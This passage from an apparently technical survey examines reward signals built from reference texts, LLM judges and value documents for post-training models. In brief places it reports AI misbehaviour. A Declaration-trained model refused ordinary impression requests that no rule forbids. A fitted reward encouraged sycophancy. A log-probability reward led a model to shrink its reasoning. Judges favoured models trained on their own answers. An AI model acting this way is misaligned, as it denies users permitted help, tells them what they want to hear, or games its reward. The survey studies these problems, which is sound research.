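| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability of the whole answer (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability (similar to RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward here, because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is tiny. At a perplexity of 3.6, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹. The update in this study subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so differences between such small numbers have practically no effect. Taking the logarithm solves this, because log-probabilities such as −256 and −250 differ enough to affect the update.

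But the log-probability reward only matched SFT, and it did so by cutting the reasoning to nine tokens, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which would push the model to write less. On short mathematics answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but later recovered. Penalties for short reasoning kept the reasoning long on the proofs but made the results worse.

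More training might help, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to earlier work in which a related method beat SFT on long answers after roughly ten times as much training. They also measured success on long answers only by the model's perplexity on the references, and equal perplexity does not mean that people would like the two models' answers equally.

Reasoning survived in the next-chapter experiment even though the reference texts averaged about 2,500 tokens. One likely reason is that an empty plan earned no reward, the same as a harmful one, so the model couldn't gain by writing less. The scorer was also frozen, whereas in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments the update trained the model directly on the reference answers, as SFT does, so the model could learn to predict them without help from the reasoning.

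### Predicting ordinary text one token at a time

Any text can supply rewards, not just novels. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads part of a document, reasons about what comes next and predicts a single token. It gets a reward only if the prediction matches the document. Every position in a document becomes a reasoning problem with a known answer, but a sensible word that the author didn't choose counts as wrong.

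*RLP* (2025) instead gives a graded reward based on how much the reasoning helps the model predict the next token, which is close to what Gurung and Lapata measured over a whole chapter. Both pretraining methods make far more text usable as a reference. But they aim to improve general reasoning and don't compare responses to a user's request, so they don't show that ordinary text can teach a model which reply people would prefer.

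The text provides information from outside the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that use such information from those that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. In the paper's experiments, the second kind of reward improved results at first and then made them worse, because training amplified the model's existing tendencies, including its mistakes.

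### Cross-model entropy: a second model instead of a reference text

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores responses without a reference text. It uses the log-probability of a response's tokens under a second model, usually from a different developer, and gives a high reward to a response that is probable under that model. Because the method measures the probability of the response's own words, rather than a novelist's words given the plan as in the next-chapter experiment, everything the reward conveys about quality comes from the second model.

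They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, with Google's Gemma 3n as the scorer, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the responses. Counting a tie as half a win, every trained model beat its starting version, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%. One trained model won 44.0% of comparisons with a version that its developers had trained with DPO. Over 805 prompts, that is a modest loss, though the paper calls it a match.

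Part of the gain did not depend on what the scorer had learned. When Gorbett and Shirazi used a scorer with random weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B still beat its starting version 55.8% of the time. The best trained scorers raised this to 70.0%, and larger ones generally did better.

Because it uses no reference text, this reward can score a familiar mistake above an unusual but correct answer. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a model might drift towards the second model's style or lose variety. They saw neither problem, but did not test long training runs. As one example of improvement, they print the trained model's reply to the question about Facebook's name that Jiang and colleagues also used. The reply begins with "No" and then gives the new name, Meta Platforms.

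## A judge that reads the reference: the RefEval experiments

Besides assigning a reference answer a probability, a language model can read it next to two responses and decide which response is better, allowing for synonyms and changes in word order. Given the reference about the treaty, a competent judge should prefer "Paris hosted the signing of the treaty in 1951" to the false sentence about Rome, which BLEU scores higher. Shi and colleagues first measured whether references help such judges agree with people, then trained two models, each on its own reference-guided judgments.

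### What the prompts ask for

The judges see an instruction and two responses, and reply only with the name of the better one. The simplest way to add a reference is to paste it into the prompt. An earlier prompt from the LLMBar benchmark does this with the label "A reference output generated by a strong AI assistant", but its judging rules don't mention the reference.

RefEval, the main prompt in the study, describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and tells the judge to check the responses' facts against it. The judge should also work out how the reference satisfies the instruction and compare how closely each response matches the reference. Content that goes beyond the reference counts against a response. The remaining instructions, which call for accuracy, brevity and precise instruction-following, also appear in a reference-free prompt that Shi and colleagues wrote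 as a baseline, so comparing the two prompts comes close to isolating the effect of the reference.

A second prompt, RefMatch, makes similarity the main criterion. The judge identifies which features of the reference are essential for the instruction, then picks the response that is more like the reference. Shared words and formatting don't count if the response fails to do what the instruction asked.

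Like the simpler metrics, both prompts can penalize a response for including true information that isn't in the reference. If a response to the treaty question added that the treaty took effect in 1952, which is true and possibly useful, the judge would have a reason to mark it down. Both prompts also present the reference as correct even when it isn't. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), discussed in the section on swapped answers, found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

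### Agreement with people

Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets with human labels. GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, because judges often favour a response for its position. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels, averaged over the 11 judges. Guessing would give 50%.

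| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar prompt, no reference | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| LLMBar prompt, reference pasted in | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| HREF prompt, no reference | 84.1 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| HREF prompt with reference | 85.3 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
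| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| RefMatch | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| RefEval | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

RefEval scores 6.8 points higher than the basic LLMBar prompt. Better wording unrelated to the reference accounts for 1.4 of those points, and the reference and the instructions for using it account for the other 5.4. Adding GPT-4o's reference to the LLMBar prompt without those instructions gained 1.7 points. When the judges wrote their own references for that prompt, they reached 73.3%, only 0.7 points less than with GPT-4o's, so without instructions they apparently made little use of the better answer.

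The HREF prompt tells the judge to compare responses with the reference, so a lack of guidance can't fully explain why it scored below RefEval. More than half of the difference comes from LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the losing response looks appealing but departs from the instruction. The HREF prompt also includes questions about helpfulness, natural language and the judge's own taste, which may draw attention to the appealing features. On MT-Bench, the HREF prompt did about as well without a reference (76.5%) as RefEval did with one (76.7%).

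These datasets favour questions with a fairly clear winner. Shi and colleagues used only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed, and left out HREF's brainstorming and open question-answering tasks, partly because they were more subjective. The 79.1% is therefore weak evidence about prompts with many good answers, which are the hardest case for any single reference.

RefEval also made the judges agree with each other more often. Two judges picked the same response 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 76.6% without a reference. Much of this is probably real improvement, since the judges' agreement with humans rose too. But judges that rely on the same reference may also repeat its mistakes, and a vote among them would not remove those mistakes.

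Some training methods, including GRPO, need a score for each response instead of a choice between two. In a separate test, the 11 judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, and the response with the higher rating counted as the winner. The judges agreed with humans 73.6% of the time with a version of RefEval and 67.8% with a basic prompt. The reference helped about as much as it did for pairs, but agreement was more than five points lower than when the judges saw both responses together.

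### Which judges gained most

Weak judges gained the most from RefEval, although part of their gain came from the wording of the prompt:

| Judge | LLMBar prompt, no reference | Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
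| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

Llama-3-8B's agreement rose by 17.4 points. Changing the prompt without adding a reference accounted for 12.2 of those points, and the reference and its instructions added the other 5.2, but the paper presents the full gain as a benefit of reference-guided judging. The benefit is clearer for Mistral-Nemo, whose score fell with the new wording alone and then rose by 9.5 points with RefEval.

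Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points from the reference, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.9, but the paper's appendix states that RefEval significantly improved on the reference-free prompts for every model. The results for individual judges average 80.0% with RefEval and 75.8% without a reference. That is a gap of 4.2 points, while the main table reports 5.4. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The pattern most likely arises because a reference supplies facts the judge lacks. If a judge lacks the fact of where the treaty was signed, it can check the response against the reference. A reference adds little when the judge already has the facts. When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, its agreement was 87.6%, compared with 86.8% without them. RefMatch lowered GPT-4o's agreement to 84.6%, so making a strong judge focus on similarity can replace better judgment.

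Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics written from reference answers helped the smallest judges most. They used judges of various sizes to train models, which scored between 25.0 and 27.9 on HealthBench when the judges had rubrics and between 22.0 and 25.4 when the judges had none. With a rubric, the smallest judge, which has 7 billion parameters, nearly caught up with the larger ones.

### Human-edited, weaker and multiple references

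To see whether strong judges could also benefit, Shi and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's own references by hand for 23 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial that it had judged wrongly while using them. The author who made the corrections saw the instructions but not the responses or the human labels. With the edited references, GPT-4o's agreement on the dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. Two open judges with 70 and 72 billion parameters improved by similar amounts.

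The dataset has 319 pairs, so each of these gains amounts to five or six more correct choices. GPT-4o had failed on all 23 pairs, so any change in its choices on them could only raise its score. The gains for the other three judges are better evidence, although those judges had probably failed on many of the same pairs. GPT-4o's results are also inconsistent, because another table in the appendix gives its agreement on this dataset as 88.9% with unedited references, which is higher than the figure with edited ones. This experiment is only weak evidence that human-quality references help frontier judges, though the idea is plausible.

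Lower-quality references reduced the judges' agreement with humans only slightly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, agreement over four datasets was 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from Mistral-Nemo and 83.4% with references from Tülu-2-7B, a small older model. Without a reference, it was 83.2% according to the table but 80.3% according to the text. Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.5%, 72.6% and 73.1% with references from the same three models, in that order, and 71.0% without a reference. Even a fairly weak answer can apparently remind a judge what the instruction requires.

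Using more references also made little difference. When the judges compared each pair several times, using a reference from a different frontier model each time, and took a majority vote, five references gave 82.3% compared with 81.4% for one. Putting three references into a single prompt gave 76.2% at best over four datasets, below the 78.2% that RefEval achieved with one. The multi-reference prompts were worded differently, so the extra text may not be the only cause of the lower score.

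### Training a model on its own judgments

For the training experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each of the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Shi and colleagues used the references twice, first as examples to copy and then as a guide for judging:

1. SFT trains the model on the reference answers for two passes.
2. The resulting model writes five responses to each prompt.
3. The same model acts as the judge and compares every pair of those responses, with the reference in view. Five responses make ten pairs.
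4. The response with the best average result becomes the preferred one, the worst becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on that pair.

If the five responses win four, three, two, one and no comparisons, DPO uses only the first and the last. A mistaken choice between two middle-ranked responses has no effect, and a response needs several wins to come first, so the method can work even when the judge is often wrong. This tolerance for error may matter a good deal, because Llama-3-8B agreed with people on only 77.5% of pairs even with RefEval. That figure is also for the original model, whereas the version after SFT did the judging during training.

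The procedure needs 600,000 comparisons, and each requires the model to read the prompt, the reference and two responses. A reward model would score each of the 300,000 responses once, so self-judging doesn't reduce computation. It does avoid collecting the preference labels needed to train a reward model.

Shi and colleagues trained two models this way. The first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through its developer's full post-training. The second, Qwen2.5-7B, had received only SFT on the Tülu 3 data after pretraining. In the table, AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and the first row shows each model before this training. ArmoRM is a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters.

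| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no reference answers | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs ranked by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs ranked by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
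| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the reference improved all four results, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. The paper's error margins are about 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 2 to 3 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval gains are therefore clear, while Qwen's 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard could be due to chance. RefEval also matched ArmoRM on Llama and did slightly better on Qwen, at least on AlpacaEval.

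On both models and both benchmarks, most of the overall improvement came from SFT and from self-judging without a reference. The paper points out that its Llama model is far ahead of one trained with SimPO and ArmoRM on the same prompts, which scored 51.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.2 on Arena-Hard. But the SimPO model was not trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers. Ranking responses with ArmoRM after SFT on those answers worked as well as RefEval, so the comparison with SimPO mostly shows the value of the SFT stage.

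### Why the metrics fell behind

ROUGE, BERTScore and RefEval ranked responses from the same models using the same references, so the comparison is fairly direct. RefEval did better than both metrics in every column, by 14 to 19 points on AlpacaEval and by 6 to 10 on Arena-Hard.

More surprisingly, a judge without a reference also did better than both reference-based metrics. It led by at least 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard it led by 4.4 points for Qwen but only 0.8 for Llama, too little to distinguish it from BERTScore. The scorer's ability to recognise a good response therefore mattered more than its access to the reference.

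The first training stage may have made the responses harder to score with these metrics. After SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers, all five responses probably have similar layouts and cover similar points. The remaining differences are often in accuracy or reasoning, which word overlap and embeddings detect poorly. In the BLEUBERI experiments, which started from rougher models, the metric did best on prompts where the model's first attempts were furthest from the reference.

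Even so, BERTScore raised Llama's score by 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 10.8 on Arena-Hard after SFT. BERTScore had almost no effect in the activation-verbalisation experiment, which also went from SFT to DPO. So starting from a model that had already learned to reproduce the references can't by itself explain that failure.

The references were also much better than the responses. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above either trained model. Similarity to a reference is most informative under these conditions. OpenAI's summarisation study showed with ROUGE that similarity can become useless once the model's responses are better than the references.

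### Results by type of task

GPT-4o sorted the benchmark prompts into coding and mathematics, information seeking, reasoning and planning, and creative tasks. In coding and mathematics, both models did substantially better with the reference-guided judge than with the reference-free one. On creative tasks, the reference-guided judge helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference for open-ended work is harder and requires more post-training, which Llama had received.

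Coding and mathematics problems also tend to have a definite answer, which a 7- or 8-billion-parameter judge may be unable to find. A reference gives the judge that answer. For a poem, a reference shows only one possible response, and a judge that looks for similarity might reject a better poem on a different theme. BLEU had the opposite strengths in Chang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because, unlike a judge, it can't recognise equivalent mathematical expressions.

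The totals don't fit this explanation perfectly. Arena-Hard has a larger share of coding and mathematics than AlpacaEval, so the reference should have helped more there, but it helped slightly less with Llama (4.9 points compared with 5.6) and clearly less with Qwen (2.3 compared with 4.9). The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the model that grades them, which may hide the effect.

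### When a weaker model writes the references

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama training with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3:

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3 references: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini references: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini references: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
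| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Then self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

RefEval still did better than the reference-free judge, which the paper presents as evidence that the method does not depend on frontier references. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, below the score from SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers alone. The references supply both the SFT examples and the text that the judge reads, and the experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which change caused the fall.

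The drop in scores seems to come mainly from SFT. Replacing DeepSeek-V3's references with GPT-4o-mini's lowered the AlpacaEval score by 25.2 points after SFT and by 28.7 points after the second stage. The second stage itself still added 15.7 points with GPT-4o-mini's references and 19.2 with DeepSeek-V3's. On Arena-Hard, it added 17.6 points with GPT-4o-mini's and 16.5 with DeepSeek-V3's. In the earlier judging test, replacing GPT-4o's references with those of a 12-billion-parameter model lowered a judge's agreement with people by less than a point, which supports the same conclusion.

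This evidence is indirect, however, because the second stage began from a different model in each run, and a weaker starting model may have more room to improve. The SFT stage also produces the judge, so weak examples could make the judge worse even if the reference it later reads is good.

The results for the reference-free judge are also hard to explain. After SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers, it raised the AlpacaEval score by 13.9 points but Arena-Hard by only 1.0, so the reference appears to add 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3's references, the two gains were similar. The reference-free run is worth repeating, because if its low Arena-Hard gain was due to chance, much of RefEval's advantage there would disappear.

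A better experiment would separately vary the references used for SFT and the references the judge reads. Researchers could start with the model trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers, sample five responses to each prompt, and have a fixed judge, perhaps the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rank them twice, first with DeepSeek-V3's references and then with GPT-4o-mini's. DPO would then train a separate copy of the model on the pairs from each ranking. Repeating this with the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers would make four runs in total. Any difference between runs with the same starting model would come from the references the judge read, and since the judge stays the same, any difference between starting models would come from SFT.

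If the model trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers still scored about 73 on AlpacaEval when the judge read GPT-4o-mini's references, that would mean the drop came from SFT. A score near 67 would mean weaker references had removed most of the benefit of showing the judge a reference. The result would affect how developers spend money, since they might need excellent answers for SFT but only adequate ones for judging.

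### Does the method avoid outside feedback?

Shi and colleagues write that their method needs no external human or AI feedback, because the model judges its own responses. This is true in that nobody outside the training loop labels preference pairs. But the model learns what to write from DeepSeek-V3's answers, and the judge then uses those answers as examples of good responses. Elsewhere, they use the more accurate term "semi-self-improvement".

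The Qwen results support the claim better than the Llama results do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned some of its judgment from its developer's post-training, which included human preference data. Qwen had received only SFT, yet it improved more in the first AlpacaEval stage and by a similar amount in the second. A model can therefore become a useful judge of its own responses without first training on preference pairs, as long as it has good answers to learn from. *Compute as Teacher* removes the outside answers as well, so the signal contains only information the model can already work out.

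A second objection is that the training results include no human ratings. A version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. If frontier models favor the same layouts or tones, training on one model's answers could raise the scores another model gives without making the responses more useful.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related bias. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the two copies against each other. Each judge tended to favour the copy trained on its own answers. Their leakage score averaged 23.6% across AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The score would be 23.6% if, for example, each copy won 61.8% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38.2% of those judged by the other model, because 61.8 is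 23.6% above the average of 50.

The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% for more distantly related models. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the teacher only chose preference pairs for DPO instead of writing answers for SFT. Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test with a different Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

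DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI graders have no publicly known relationship of this kind, so this bias is less of a concern for the main results. It could still be present, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a grader is neutral. The score for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B was close to zero with Mistral-7B, so neither judge especially favoured its own student. But two judges with the same preferences would produce the same result.

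The test with GPT-4o-mini's references is more exposed to leakage, because OpenAI made both the model that wrote them and the models that graded the results. But leakage probably can't explain RefEval's whole advantage on Arena-Hard. If it had inflated the score of 58.3 by 8.9%, the corrected score would be about 54, still well above the 41.7 achieved with the reference-free judge. The reference-free model had also trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers, so its score should have benefited too.

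The judging experiments provide some independent support, because people labelled those pairs and the judges agreed with their labels more often when given references. The experiments don't show whether people would prefer the trained models' responses. A blind human comparison of the models trained with and without references in the judging stage would test that directly, since both had the same SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers.

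## Documents that state values or rules

RefEval's judge always had a reference answer to the same prompt, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't answer any prompt. A judge can apply its article on privacy only when the prompt involves privacy, such as a question about whether an employer may read staff messages. Developers who want to use such a document therefore have to generate prompts from it first, and often responses too, usually with a language model.

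A judge can then score the responses against the document. A model can instead write a response that deliberately breaks the rules, which serves as the rejected half of a preference pair without any scoring.

### Turning the Universal Declaration into training data

Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, wrote the wrong answers deliberately. They used the Declaration and IBM's business conduct guidelines to train Mistral-7B-Instruct. After a program had split the Declaration into 38 passages, a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, did all the writing:

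1. For SFT, Mixtral wrote varied questions about each passage and answered them from the passage alone.
2. For the preference pairs, it first discarded passages that contained no values. It then wrote questions about the rest, each with one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it.

The faithful answer automatically became the preferred one. The training data from the Declaration came to 64,000 SFT examples, about 1,700 per passage, and 76,000 preference pairs. Mistral was trained first on the SFT examples and then on the pairs with DPO.

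In the table, BLEU measures overlap with Mixtral's answers to test questions. A model's win rate is the average share of comparisons it won against the study's other models, according to the open judge model Prometheus-2.

| Training | Declaration: BLEU | Declaration: win rate | IBM: BLEU | IBM: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text of the document, passage in prompt | 22.9 | 0.497 | 26.1 | 0.524 |
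| SFT, passage in prompt | 31.3 | 0.492 | 32.7 | 0.389 |
| SFT | 35.6 | 0.649 | 36.7 | 0.603 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.7 | 0.640 | 38.5 | 0.615 |

The paper states that the DPO model was best on every metric, but its win rate on the Declaration was slightly below SFT's. When the judge compared these two models directly, each won more often when its response came first (55.9% for SFT and 52.9% for DPO), so they were practically tied.

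It is also unclear how much SFT helped, because the table doesn't include an untrained model. The baseline, the raw-text model, appears only with a relevant passage in its prompt. Adding a passage made the SFT and DPO models worse, so it may have made the baseline worse too.

### Why DPO added almost nothing

The most likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Padhi and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ for DPO, a hundred times lower than for SFT, so the model may barely have changed. They don't report a run with a higher rate.

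The preferred answers also contained little new information, since they came from the same passages and the same model as the SFT data. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO pairs built from the sonnets already used for SFT raised a text-overlap score by only 0.19 points. But pairs built from new sonnets raised it by only 0.28, so reusing sonnets can't fully explain the small gain.

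The rejected answers may have been too obviously wrong. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, but if the model would never have written that answer, users won't notice a difference. One test question was whether an IBM employee who learns of a planned acquisition can buy the target's shares before the announcement. The SFT model already answered no, and the DPO model gave the same answer with an added warning about fines and prison.

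Using more realistic mistakes as rejected responses does not guarantee a gain either. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven experts spend about a year turning a framework of Islamic ethics into training data. The rejected responses were real model outputs that the experts judged unacceptable. In blind comparisons on 150 prompts, experts preferred the SFT model 51.3% of the time and the baseline 14.4%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs gave a much closer result, 28.0% to 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.166). Good examples may already teach much of what such a document can convey.

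In the experiment with the Declaration, no person wrote or checked the training data. Mixtral's outputs determined which situations each article covered and what the article required, so Mistral learned Mixtral's interpretation. Mistral may also have learned some of Mixtral's habits. When asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the untrained model gave one, but the trained model answered that it was unable to do impressions, although nothing in the Declaration forbids them.

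### Scoring with and without the standard

Scoring real responses means that no one has to script a wrong answer, but the result still depends on which model applies the document, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues. It can also be hard to tell what a model learns from a pair. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini picked the response that better fitted a randomly selected principle, but the principle might have little to do with the prompt, and the chosen response might also be longer or clearer.

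In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS), Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) score every response twice. DeepSeek-V3.2 takes one criterion, such as an article of a statute, and writes prompts for which the criterion should matter. Models of different sizes, up to 235 billion parameters, then write 20 responses to each prompt. DeepSeek gives each response a score from 1 to 10 for how well it meets the criterion (A). It also scores each response's overall quality (B), using a separate prompt that doesn't mention the criterion.

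The first filter checks whether the criterion matters for a prompt. It splits the responses into those with A above 7 and those below, then compares the two groups' average B scores. CAPS drops the prompt if the averages differ by less than half a standard deviation, as would happen if the criterion were "cite legal sources" and the prompt asked for a poem. It also drops the prompt if they differ by more than two standard deviations, because the distinction is probably trivial.

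The second filter looks at individual pairs. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the differences between the preferred and rejected responses on the two scores, the attribution ratio is:

$$\text{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

CAPS keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. In one example, a painter's unregistered studio borrows 200,000 yuan, and the painter gives away most of its assets before repaying. Both responses correctly say that the lender can demand the money from the painter personally. The preferred response cites Article 104 of China's Civil Code, which makes the founder of such an organisation liable for its debts. The rejected response relies on a rule that applies only to registered companies. The responses score 9 and 5 on the criterion, so Δ_A is 4, and 9 and 7 on overall quality, so Δ_B is 2. The ratio is 1.

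If the gaps were 2 on the criterion and 5 overall, the ratio would be 0.4 and CAPS would drop the pair, since most of the difference would seem to come from something other than the criterion. CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by AR × Δ_B, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. A pair therefore ranks highly only if the preferred response is clearly better on both scores.

A high ratio makes it less likely that a pair mainly teaches length or polish, but it doesn't prove that the criterion caused the difference in overall quality. In the painter's case, the two-point gap could come from clearer writing. Both gaps must also be positive, so CAPS discards any pair in which the response that better follows the criterion scores lower overall. A developer could not use this method to teach rules that conflict with how DeepSeek scores overall quality.

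### Legal and general results

For law, about 2,000 provisions from six Chinese statutes produced 6,158 pairs. For general use, the criteria came from HelpSteer3, the human-labelled preference dataset, and produced 20,000 pairs. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. IFBench, like IFEval, tests instruction-following. PLawBench and MSLR test legal skills.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing | PLawBench | MSLR |
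|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 41.3 | 55.6 |
| DPO on 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| SFT on 10,000 legal examples | – | – | – | – | 26.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO on CAPS pairs (general or legal) | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 | 47.9 | 61.6 |

The legal result is the better evidence that a document can replace preference labels, because the statutes came with no labels, but the general criteria describe what human annotators had preferred, so pairs based on them reuse human judgments. Qwen3-14B also gained about five points on each legal test. On IFBench, a model trained on 6,500 CAPS pairs, using criteria from 5,000 human-labelled pairs, scored 32.3, compared with 31.3 for a model trained on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, so a one-point difference may be noise.

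Pairing responses at random lowered the PLawBench score to 33.4, so how pairs are selected matters. Selecting pairs by overall quality alone gave 42.5, and selecting by the criterion alone gave 44.1. Using both scores without either filter gave 46.2, so the filters added only 1.7 points on PLawBench, compared with 6.3 on IFBench.

Some of the legal gain may come from the larger models that wrote some of the responses. On IFBench, SFT on a 235-billion-parameter model's answers slightly lowered the score, which suggests that copying a stronger model doesn't explain the general gains. Wang and colleagues did not run this control for law.

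DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote all the prompts and gave both scores, so a misreading of a statute could affect every stage. Replacing the judge of overall quality with three other models barely changed which pairs ranked highest, but this test covered only 50 pairs. The scoring is also expensive. A medical version needed 5.4 million judge calls for about 2,000 pairs and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900. That is 80 to 95 cents per pair, close to the price of some human labels.

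A strong model's role can be limited to translating the document into rules. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, into 329 separately scored items. Three smaller models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, then scored responses on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments. Each model also ranked the responses, and a linear formula fitted to its rankings gave each item a weight. The researchers then used SFT to train each model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

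Developers can inspect and change these weights. Gaebler and colleagues found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. A judge can't detect sycophancy from one response, because the model might have agreed with the user anyway. The judge therefore compares the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

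### Swapping laws and inventing citations

Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, used false citations to create rejected answers about European financial regulation. They did not need to generate questions, because two EU regulators publish questions from firms with official answers. The pipeline had four steps:

1. Llama-3.3-70B and Apertus-70B each answered 2,134 questions.
2. Three judge models from other developers compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance to the topic and citations.
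3. A pair stayed in if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one saw a gap of 1.5 points or more. This left 359 pairs.
4. The pipeline then corrupted the rejected answer.

A law swap changes the law but keeps the article number, so "Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, Art. 28(3)" becomes "Directive 2011/61/EU, Art. 28(3)". An article swap changes only the article number. Other corruptions add an invented citation or an unsupported claim, or combine several errors.

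The paper is inconsistent about which answer is corrupted. One passage describes corrupting a copy of the preferred answer, while another describes corrupting the answer the judges had already rejected. In the appendix, the official answer is the preferred one. A corrupted copy would differ from the preferred answer only in the false citation, whereas a corrupted version of the rejected answer would also differ in accuracy, completeness and style.

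All three judges preferred the same answer for 40% of questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.68 to 0.78 for accuracy and 0.70 to 0.74 for completeness. The judges agreed least on citation quality, which most of the corruptions target. Alpha there was 0.41, 0.35 and 0.01 for the three pairs of judges.

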